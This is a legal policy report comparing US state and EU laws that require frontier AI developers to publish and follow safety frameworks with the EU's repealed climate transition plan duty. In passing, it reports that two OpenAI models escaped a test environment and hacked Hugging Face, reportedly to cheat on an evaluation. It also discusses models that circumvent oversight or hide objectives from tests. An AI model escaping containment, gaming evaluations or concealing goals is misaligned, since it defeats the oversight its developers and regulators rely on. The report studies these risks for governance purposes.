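# Legal duties to publish and follow frontier AI safety frameworks, compared with climate transition plan duties

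## What is a plan duty, and who is under one?

A plan duty is a legal duty on a company to write a plan for managing a stated risk and, in its stronger versions, to carry out that plan. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have placed such a duty on the largest AI developers, and the European Union expects something similar from the same companies. The risk is that a very capable AI model contributes to a disaster, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack that no human is directing. The EU had already created a plan duty for climate in 2024, when it required large companies in every industry to write and carry out a plan for bringing their business into line with the Paris climate agreement. It withdrew that duty in 2026, before any company had to comply.

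Under a plan duty, legislators name the risk and usually the topics that the plan must cover, but the company decides how much risk is too much and what it will do about it. In most safety law, a regulator sets the limit, such as the amount a factory may emit. Plan duties make most sense where companies understand the risk much better than officials do. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make roughly this case for California's law in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment: the companies hold much of the expertise, so they design the precautions and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims.

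A plan duty can require a company to do up to three things: write a plan, disclose it and follow it. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) puts all three in one clause, which requires a covered developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its plan. It helps to separate these requirements because they need different kinds of proof. Anyone can check that a company has published a plan, but whether the company followed it depends on what its engineers did, which outsiders rarely see. The requirements also work against one another, because a company that must publish its promises, and pays a penalty for breaking them, has a reason to promise little.

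### From company policy to statute

A general-purpose AI model learns from a broad body of data and can then do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots and coding agents. People in the field call the most capable ones at any given time frontier models. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so American legislators used the amount of computation that goes into training instead. In all three states, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A cluster of chips performing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to perform that many, though the largest developers own clusters many times faster.

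A safety framework is the developer's written procedure for handling such models, or in the words of SB 53, "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". It typically names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, describes how to test for them, and commits the developer to certain safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. Companies wrote these documents before any law required them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The same month, around an intergovernmental summit in Seoul, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish such frameworks, though no one had the power to enforce the promise. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison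 of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, counts 20 signatories.

Legislators adopted a format that companies had already accepted during this voluntary period, but they were dissatisfied with how companies were using it. The California Legislature found that the major developers had made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. New York's legislators adopted the same finding almost word for word. While the state bills were under discussion, Anthropic put forward its own transparency proposal and offered it to legislators as a template.

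Before California passed its current law, State Senator Scott Wiener carried a much more demanding bill, SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it would have placed duties on auditors and companies that sell computing power as well as on developers. Industry opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected in part that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

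Newsom also commissioned a study from outside experts, published in June 2025 as the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. The report stressed transparency and proposed that independent experts test models. Ziosi and colleagues trace the "trust but verify" approach to it. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, left out the shutdown requirement and focused on the published framework. Legislators added a compulsory outside evaluator in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. It still classifies models by the size of their training run, which suggests that SB 1047 did not fail because of objections to that criterion.

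The other two states then moved towards California's text. New York's legislators had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December (A&O Shearman, *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*), after legislators agreed to amend it. In her accompanying memorandum, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which brought the act into line with SB 53. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The Illinois act follows the same pattern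 but restores the compulsory yearly outside audit that California had dropped.

CSIS concludes that the most burdensome bills have failed, while those that mirror existing industry practice have become law. That seems right for these states, though the Illinois audit is a partial exception. It also means that the laws build on documents written by the companies they now bind.

### Which developers the thresholds catch

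Under the state laws, only large frontier developers have to write, publish and follow a framework. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to, and it counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Other frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about each new model and reporting serious incidents.

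A developer must add the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that adjust a finished model) to that of the original run, so this later work can push a model over the compute threshold. In California and New York, the definition of a frontier developer also includes anyone who has begun a training run and intends to use that much computation, so a company can be covered before its model is finished.

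The revenue test is easier to criticize, because revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. The test is a simple way to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, as California's legislators wanted. But a start-up could raise several billion dollars from investors, spend most of it on one training run, and have no plan duty until the calendar year after its revenue passed $500 million. The test also counts affiliates' revenue, but that addresses a different case, in which a rich parent company puts its laboratory in a subsidiary that sells nothing. The Legislature partly acknowledged this problem in its findings, which state that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the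 definitions, but any update would require the Legislature to change the law.

SB 53 does not provide for a public list of the companies it covers, but New York and Illinois will each have one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement, and it requires the responsible office to publish the names of those that have filed. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a nearly identical rule. New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research.

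The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Act has no revenue test, so the start-up in the example above would be under the European rules from the beginning. A provider of a systemic-risk model may sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, and rely on it to show that it complies with the Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out the European version of the framework.

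### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

The three states share one definition of catastrophic risk, and it is narrower than the phrase suggests. It begins with scale: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

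- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This list leaves out many harms. If a criminal gang used a model as an assistant and directed every step of an attack on a hospital network, the attack would appear to fall outside the definition even if it killed more than 50 people, because humans were overseeing the conduct. Yet California's findings mention AI-enabled hacking among the dangers behind the law. A million small frauds probably would not count as a single incident, and the list does not include political manipulation or discrimination.

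The definition also expressly excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form outside a general-purpose model, from lawful federal government activity, and from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale. The effect may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of monetary damage. CSIS reads the European approach as including large-scale manipulation, disruption of infrastructure,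 violations of rights and environmental harm, and concludes that the EU regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any US state law.

The European duty covers more subjects, but it is not necessarily more demanding, because a broader definition does not make a company's commitments on any subject stricter. A narrow definition limits what a developer must write about in its framework, but the developer can still include other risks.

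### The climate comparator

A climate transition plan is a company's plan for changing its business to fit a stated climate goal, with targets, actions and funding. A steelmaker's plan might set emissions targets for 2030 and 2040, list the furnaces the company will replace and the year for each, and show where the money will come from. Much like a safety framework, the plan commits a company now to conduct years ahead, on a risk that falls mostly on other people, and is based on information held mostly inside the company. An important difference throughout this comparison is that companies can measure their emissions in tonnes and compare one year with the next, despite some disagreement about method, while no one has an equivalent unit for how close a model is to helping someone build a weapon.

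The EU made climate transition plans compulsory in Article 22 of its corporate sustainability due diligence directive of 13 June 2024, *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. Rocha's *The EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* traces the article to Article 15 of a Commission proposal of February 2022. The final version required companies to "adopt and put into effect" a plan that aimed to make their business model and strategy compatible with limiting global warming to 1.5 °C. The plan had to contain dated targets, the actions and investment needed to meet them, and an account of the role of the company's governing bodies. Negotiators settled on a duty of effort, under which a company had to make a real attempt to carry out its plan, but missing a target would not by itself have put it in breach.

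The EU also has a much weaker duty, which is only to disclose. According to the Chancery Lane Project, a group of lawyers that drafts climate clauses for contracts, companies under the EU's corporate sustainability reporting directive must disclose their transition plan or explain otherwise, whereas Article 22 of the due diligence directive obliged them to have a plan, fixed its minimum contents and required them to implement it. Under the reporting directive, a company with no plan can comply by saying so. It can also abandon a plan the following year if it reports the change truthfully, and any pressure to do better has to come from investors, customers and campaigners. Companies within the reporting directive must still disclose a plan if they have one, but *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) has repealed Article 22, so the due diligence directive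 no longer obliges any company to adopt a plan or carry one out.

### Dates, coverage and authorities

The AI duties start at different times. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's duties begin in two stages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The disclosure statement and whistleblower rules apply from 1 January 2027, and the duty to have a framework and the audit requirement apply from 1 January 2028. Illinois will therefore have a public list of large frontier developers a year before it can require a framework from any of them.

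Article 22 was repealed before any company had to comply with it. Under the original timetable, summarised in Climate Change Laws of the World's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, member states had until July 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the first companies had to comply from July 2027. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms* (2026) reports that the EU postponed the deadline for national law by a year in April 2025. The repeal came into force on 18 March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements*. There is therefore no record of companies obeying or breaching Article 22, so a comparison can draw only on its text, the arguments over that text, and how it was repealed.

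It would also have applied to far more companies. Several thousand across the economy exceed its general thresholds of 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, while the AI rules cover only the few developers that can afford a frontier training run.

| Regime | Date of adoption | Date of effect | Covered companies | Responsible authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations, with revenue over $500 million | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General enforces |
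| New York: RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds as California | An office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General brings penalty cases |
| Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 | Same thresholds as California | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General enforces |
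| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Act 13 June 2024; Code 10 July 2025 | Duties 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumption above 10^25 training operations) | AI Office of the European Commission |
| EU: Article 22, climate transition plans | 13 June 2024 | Never; repeal in force 18 March 2026 | In general, companies with over 1,000 employees and over €450 million turnover | A supervisory authority in each member state |

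## What do the American state laws require a framework to say?

Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, which SB 53 added, lists the subjects that a large frontier developer must write about in its framework. For nearly all of them, it lets the developer decide what to do. New York's legislators copied most of that section, and Illinois follows the same pattern.

### Write, implement, comply with and publish

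The main clause gives the developer four duties. One is to write the framework, so an unwritten habit of careful testing is not enough. Another is to publish it "clearly and conspicuously" on the developer's own website, which presumably rules out a file that no other page links to.

The California Legislature did not define "implement" or "comply with". In ordinary usage, a company implements a framework when it sets up what the framework describes, for instance by hiring testers or giving a committee the power to stop a release. It complies when it acts as the framework provides whenever it applies. A company that sets up the committee and then releases a model without consulting it has implemented its framework but not complied with it. A company can also comply without implementing. If its framework promises strong safeguards for any model above a certain threshold, and no model has reached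 the threshold yet, the company has broken no promise, but it can hardly claim to have implemented the framework if it has done nothing to prepare the safeguards.

A developer that has not prepared to carry out its framework may be hard to punish under SB 53. The penalty clause covers a developer that fails to publish a compliant document or to comply with its own framework, but it does not mention implementation. The Attorney General would probably have to argue that a company that cannot carry out its framework is already failing to comply with it. The official summary at the head of the act mentions writing, implementing and publishing a framework, but not complying with it. The summary has no legal force, however, and the operative text includes the duty to comply, which turns a company's own promises into legal obligations.

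### Ten topics and few minimum standards

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics. The statute gives them as a single list, but they fall into four groups:

- Dangerous capabilities: how the developer sets and tests the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies as a result, how it reviews both before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it manages the risks of in-house use, including a model that gets around the company's oversight.
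- Outside standards and outside people: how it takes account of national standards, international standards and industry best practice, and how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards.
- Security and emergencies: how it protects the weights of unreleased models, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, the serious events that it must report to the state.
- Running the framework: what internal governance makes sure that staff carry it out, and when the developer will revisit and update it.

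Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The security topic covers only unreleased weights, presumably because there is no point in guarding weights that a company has already put on the internet.

A developer that never uses outside evaluators could apparently address the third-party topic by saying so. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, supports this reading. The committee writes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. It also reports that legislators had simplified the disclosure requirements to meet opponents' objections. The climate duty in Article 22 was stricter here because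 it prescribed dated targets and the goal they had to serve.

Companies can therefore treat one topic precisely and another loosely in the same document. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI writes that two outside standards for AI risk inform its approach, ISO 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, but it does not promise to meet either. Its thresholds are much more specific, setting out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. A model reaches the middle weapons tier when, for example, it can give people with only a basic technical background enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. Both passages probably satisfy California's text, though only the thresholds give an outsider much to check.

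Internal use is a harder case. SB 53 requires a framework to address any catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI writes that its process covers models it has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. That is narrower than what SB 53 lists. But if the law requires only a description of the developer's approach, honestly describing a limited approach may be enough.

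In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, reportedly to find information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company asked the state in August to go beyond publishing and reporting rules. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development and a requirement that developers monitor new models during training and evaluation for events such as break-ins to computer systems. Such a rule would require developers to take a specific precaution rather than write about a subject.

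Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect established companies from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the precautions might also be necessary. His objection is weak while the framework duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would be stronger if California extended the new requirements to smaller companies.

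### A report on each new model

A framework covers a developer's models in general. When a developer deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must also publish a transparency report about that particular model, no later than the moment of deployment. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must give basic facts such as the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way for people to contact the company. A large frontier developer must add summaries of four things:

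- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took to fulfil its framework for this model.

The largest developers already publish "system cards", long documents about a model's capabilities and safety tests, with their releases. SB 53 allows them to put the required information there. For these companies, the transparency report requirement mostly makes an existing practice compulsory, but the summary of steps taken under the framework is useful to outsiders. If a company's framework commits it to a certain test before every release, readers can look for that test in the report and ask the company about it if it is missing.

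Developers have considerable control over when they must report. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for development or evaluation. A company can therefore use a powerful model in-house for months before it has to publish a report. It sends summaries of the risks from in-house use confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed assessments of in-house models from the public disclosure rules as another concession to opponents.

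The developer also largely decides what counts as a substantial modification. The law does not define the phrase, but requires the developer to explain in its framework how it decides. This matters because companies revise their models often. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a later version of a model needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and the company also believes that the change could materially undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the model's risks. An outsider could perhaps test the claim about performance, but has no way to know what the company believes.

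### False statements and redactions

SB 53 bans "materially false or misleading" statements by any frontier developer about the catastrophic risks that its models pose or how it manages them. It also forbids large frontier developers from making such statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. The ban is not limited to documents the law requires, so it appears to cover blog posts, interviews and testimony too.

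This ban covers conduct that the duty to comply would miss. Suppose a company's framework doesn't promise outside testing. The company would break the law, while still following its framework, if it falsely announced that independent experts had tested its new model.

An exception covers statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, and an executive who sincerely believed a model was safe but had not looked at the test results would meet the first but probably not the second. Legislators added this exception, too, in response to opponents.

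The exception may matter because developers often cannot prove what they would like to claim. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests of a model's outward behaviour cannot establish that it has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that has none. A developer might run all the usual tests, report that it found no hidden objectives, and later learn that the model had one. It would have a good claim to the exception if it had been open about what the tests could detect, but a much weaker claim if it had announced that the model certainly had no hidden objectives. The exception gives developers some reason to publish the limits of their evidence along with their conclusions.

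Developers may redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the type of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. They do not need an official's approval to redact, and the section does not require them to send the full text to the state.

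Some redactions are sensible, since a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. Redacting trade secrets is more troublesome, because a company might argue that its test methods are trade secrets, and outsiders need to know the methods to judge the results. A redacted promise probably still binds the developer, because the redaction rule affects only what the developer publishes, but the public could not tell if the developer broke that promise.

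### What New York and Illinois change

Developers must follow the 2026 version of the RAISE Act, which replaced the text that Governor Hochul signed on 19 December 2025. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the replacement on 8 January 2026 as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The bill repealed the whole article and inserted a new one under the same number. It also moved the starting date from the ninetieth day after the act became law to 1 January 2027. The ninetieth day after 19 December was 19 March 2026, and Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March, so the old text may technically have been in force for about a week. Commentary from 2025 on the RAISE Act generally describes provisions that no longer exist.

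New York's new article contains California's ten topics, and its rules on transparency reports, false statements and redactions are nearly identical to California's. But California requires a framework that "describes how" the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" it.

A developer might write, for example, that it takes a risk-based approach to the security of model weights. That could pass in California as a description of an approach, but it is not the detailed account of how the company handles security that New York's act requires. Such an account would have to cover at least who can access the weights and what controls they face. New York's act is not yet in force, so no court has applied this wording. The wording also governs the quality of the description, not of the precautions, and a company can describe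 a weak precaution in great detail. Still, most developers will probably prefer one framework for every state, in which case New York's wording may determine how much detail Californians get.

The disclosure statement that large frontier developers must file in New York goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It is about the company and contains nothing on safety. The New York State Senate requires it to give:

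- the developer's name, and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York;
- its significant owners;
- three people whom officials can contact.

A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the previous five years. The threshold is 50 percent if the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, so a subsidiary of a listed technology company might name only its parent. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model passes to someone else. They also share the cost of running the office.

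The same office may make rules to carry out the act, and this could be a larger difference from California than the wording on detail. It may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include requiring information after a critical safety incident and requiring developers to send their frameworks to the office. Until the office makes such a rule, developers must publish their frameworks but need not file them with anyone. The power appears to cover only information requirements. A rule that every developer must report the results of a certain kind of test would fit the text, but a ban on releasing models with a certain score would be hard to justify under it. No California agency has a comparable power over frameworks, so new reporting requirements or limits on release would have to come from the Legislature.

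Like California and New York, Illinois requires developers to publish a framework, and like New York, it also requires a disclosure statement. Its framework duty does not begin until 1 January 2028, when developers will have had two years of practice under California's law.

### "Will", "may" and "aims to"

Because a developer writes its own framework, it also chooses how firmly to commit itself. Suppose a large frontier developer publishes this framework:

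> The company will test every frontier model for its ability to help make biological weapons before deploying it. The company may ask outside experts to review the results. The company aims to prevent the theft of unreleased model weights.

Under the "will" sentence, a court could determine from dated records whether the company deployed a frontier model and whether it ran the test first. If it deployed the model without the test, it broke its framework. But the sentence sets no standard for the test, so a company that asked the model ten easy questions could argue that it had complied. The company also hasn't promised to do anything about a bad result.

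A sentence saying that a company "may" consult outside experts gives a court almost nothing to enforce, because a company that never consults one still complies with it. The company could get into trouble only by making a false claim, such as stating in a transparency report that experts had reviewed the results when they had not.

The "aims to" sentence is somewhere in between. A theft would not put the company in breach, since a company can aim at something and fail. But if it had no security staff and no access controls, the Attorney General could argue that it had no such aim and had misled the public about how it manages risk, and a court could punish it. A court would find it hard to punish a company that had made a poor effort.

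This framework would not be lawful, because it omits most of the ten topics. In California, the company could perhaps cover the missing topics by adding seven or eight more "may" sentences. That would be harder in New York, which requires detail on how the developer "handles" each topic.

Real frameworks mix all these forms. OpenAI writes that it "will complete a Framework Assessment at least once every 12 months", and a court could check the dates. It also writes that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. Google DeepMind uses the term "critical capability level" for a capability that could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and states that it will assess how close a model is to such a level once the model reaches an alert threshold. Elsewhere it makes its own opinion the test, saying that a model that has reached such a level for misuse should have security at a recommended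 level unless the company can "otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". A court could find out whether the company made that assessment, but would have little basis for holding that it was wrong.

Many other sentences are in the present tense and read as descriptions, such as OpenAI's statement that it limits access to model parameters to authorized personnel. The law requires a company to comply with its whole framework, so a company that dropped such a practice would have trouble arguing that the sentence was only a description.

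Even a firm commitment can be unclear. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was over a passage in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework about safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group read it as requiring those safeguards for any model with a "high" cybersecurity risk, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model with that rating. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It judged from indirect tests and expert opinion that this model could not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy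 group Encode, said the passage did not look ambiguous to him.

SB 53 provides that courts should construe the act itself liberally to achieve its purposes, but it has no rule for interpreting an unclear sentence in a company's framework. If courts accept any plausible reading the company offers, developers will have a reason to write vaguely. A better rule would hold the company to what an informed member of the public would have understood the text to mean before the dispute began, since frameworks are published to let the public know what to expect.

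### Which document does the law enforce?

Most leading developers had a safety policy before SB 53 took effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Such a company could use its existing policy as the framework the law requires or write a separate document.

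Anthropic chose to write a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), published on 19 December, announced that a new Frontier Compliance Framework would serve for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to set out how it would comply.

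OpenAI later took the same course. On 28 May 2026, it published its Frontier Governance Framework and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own approach (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* dates version 3.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework to 22 September 2025, and the company issued version 3.1 in April 2026. A member of the research organisation GovAI reviewed that update in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and found that the company did not appear to have introduced a separate compliance document.

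| Developer | Own safety policy | Separate compliance document |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework, 19 December 2025 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Apparently none |

The situation is less clear for the other developers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, lists Meta and xAI among the companies that published or updated fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. It does not distinguish documents published to comply with the law from voluntary ones.

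SB 53 requires a developer to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" but has no procedure for designating that document, so in practice companies designate it themselves. OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that this document "is our Frontier AI Framework" under the California law. The Attorney General could object that the statutory definition, documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, fits the voluntary policies just as well. A company would reply that the law requires one framework and that it has named one. The company's argument seems stronger, especially if it labelled the other document voluntary from the start. OpenAI has complicated its own case slightly by writing that its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and by referring readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it decides on deployments.

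The choice of document can decide a case. The Midas Project based its accusation on the Preparedness Framework, and in the replies that Nolan reports, OpenAI disputed the group's reading of that document without denying that it was binding. OpenAI has since published the Frontier Governance Framework, and a group making the same accusation today would have to rely on that document, which has no rule tying a level of cybersecurity risk to particular safeguards against deception or sabotage. In it, OpenAI promises more generally not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. A breach of that promise would be much harder to prove, because OpenAI itself decides whether the risk is acceptable, with reference to its capability tiers. Whether a model has reached a new tier depends on test results and on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

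One reasonable argument for keeping two documents is that a company that faces penalties for breaking its framework may be more willing to make ambitious or experimental promises elsewhere. OpenAI adds that its own policy uses different definitions of catastrophic risk and does not depend on the legal compute thresholds. The GovAI reviewer nevertheless considers the separation unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's single document. With two documents, the public has to work out which promises are binding, and the most ambitious ones probably aren't. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify any material change to the document that the law covers, so Anthropic's statement that the law ensures safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" is true of its compliance framework but not of promises that appear only in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

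SB 53's ban on false statements still gives those promises some legal weight. If Anthropic claimed to be following its voluntary policy when it was not, it would be making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which the law forbids whichever document the promise is in. A developer may legally drop a voluntary promise, as long as it does not claim to still be keeping it.

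## What does the EU Code of Practice require, and is it binding?

California's SB 53 legally requires developers to follow their frameworks. The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for the most capable models, but writing a framework is not one of them. That requirement comes from the Code of Practice, which companies can choose not to sign. The Code requires more than SB 53 on most points other than publication, and most of the leading developers have signed it. How far it binds them depends on how it relates to the Act.

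### Article 55 and the ways to satisfy it

The binding duties are in Article 55 of the Act, which Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces. Anyone who provides a general-purpose model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model by standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks that it may pose at EU level;
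- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

These duties apply to a provider whether or not it has signed the Code. They have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

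Article 55 requires companies to manage the risk itself and leaves the plan to the Code. Its duties would be hard to meet without some planning, but a company could, in principle, test each model, fix the problems it found and secure its servers without ever adopting a general framework. Article 22, the repealed climate provision, required companies to have a plan but did not require them to achieve the result.

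A provider can show that it complies with Article 55 in three ways. It can follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Following one gives the provider a presumption of conformity, so officials start by assuming that it complies. Until such a standard exists, the provider can rely on a code of practice. If it does neither, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether they are good enough.

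Article 56 provides for the codes. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of this one, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is adequate for showing compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance by other methods. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were also expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. In early 2026, signatories including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft joined a task force, led by the AI Office, that discusses guidance and technical developments (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*).

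A company that signs the Code and follows every measure could still, at least in theory, breach Article 55 of the Act. The Code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm COBALT. They postponed many of the rules for "high-risk" systems, a separate category of AI used in certain products and sensitive settings, but did not change Article 55 or postpone its duties. They also removed the Commission's power under Article 56 to approve a code through an implementing act, a formal legal measure, and "give it a general validity within the Union" (the old text is on ai-act-law.eu). According to the recitals to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's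 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity, so formal approval is not strictly necessary. The Commission must still assess whether a code covers the duties in Article 55 and publish its conclusion.

The amendments changed very little in practice for signatories, but they made it harder to argue that the Code is law, because they removed one way it could have gained wider legal force.

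### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission's list from September 2026 is shorter and does not explain the difference. Its 21 full signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

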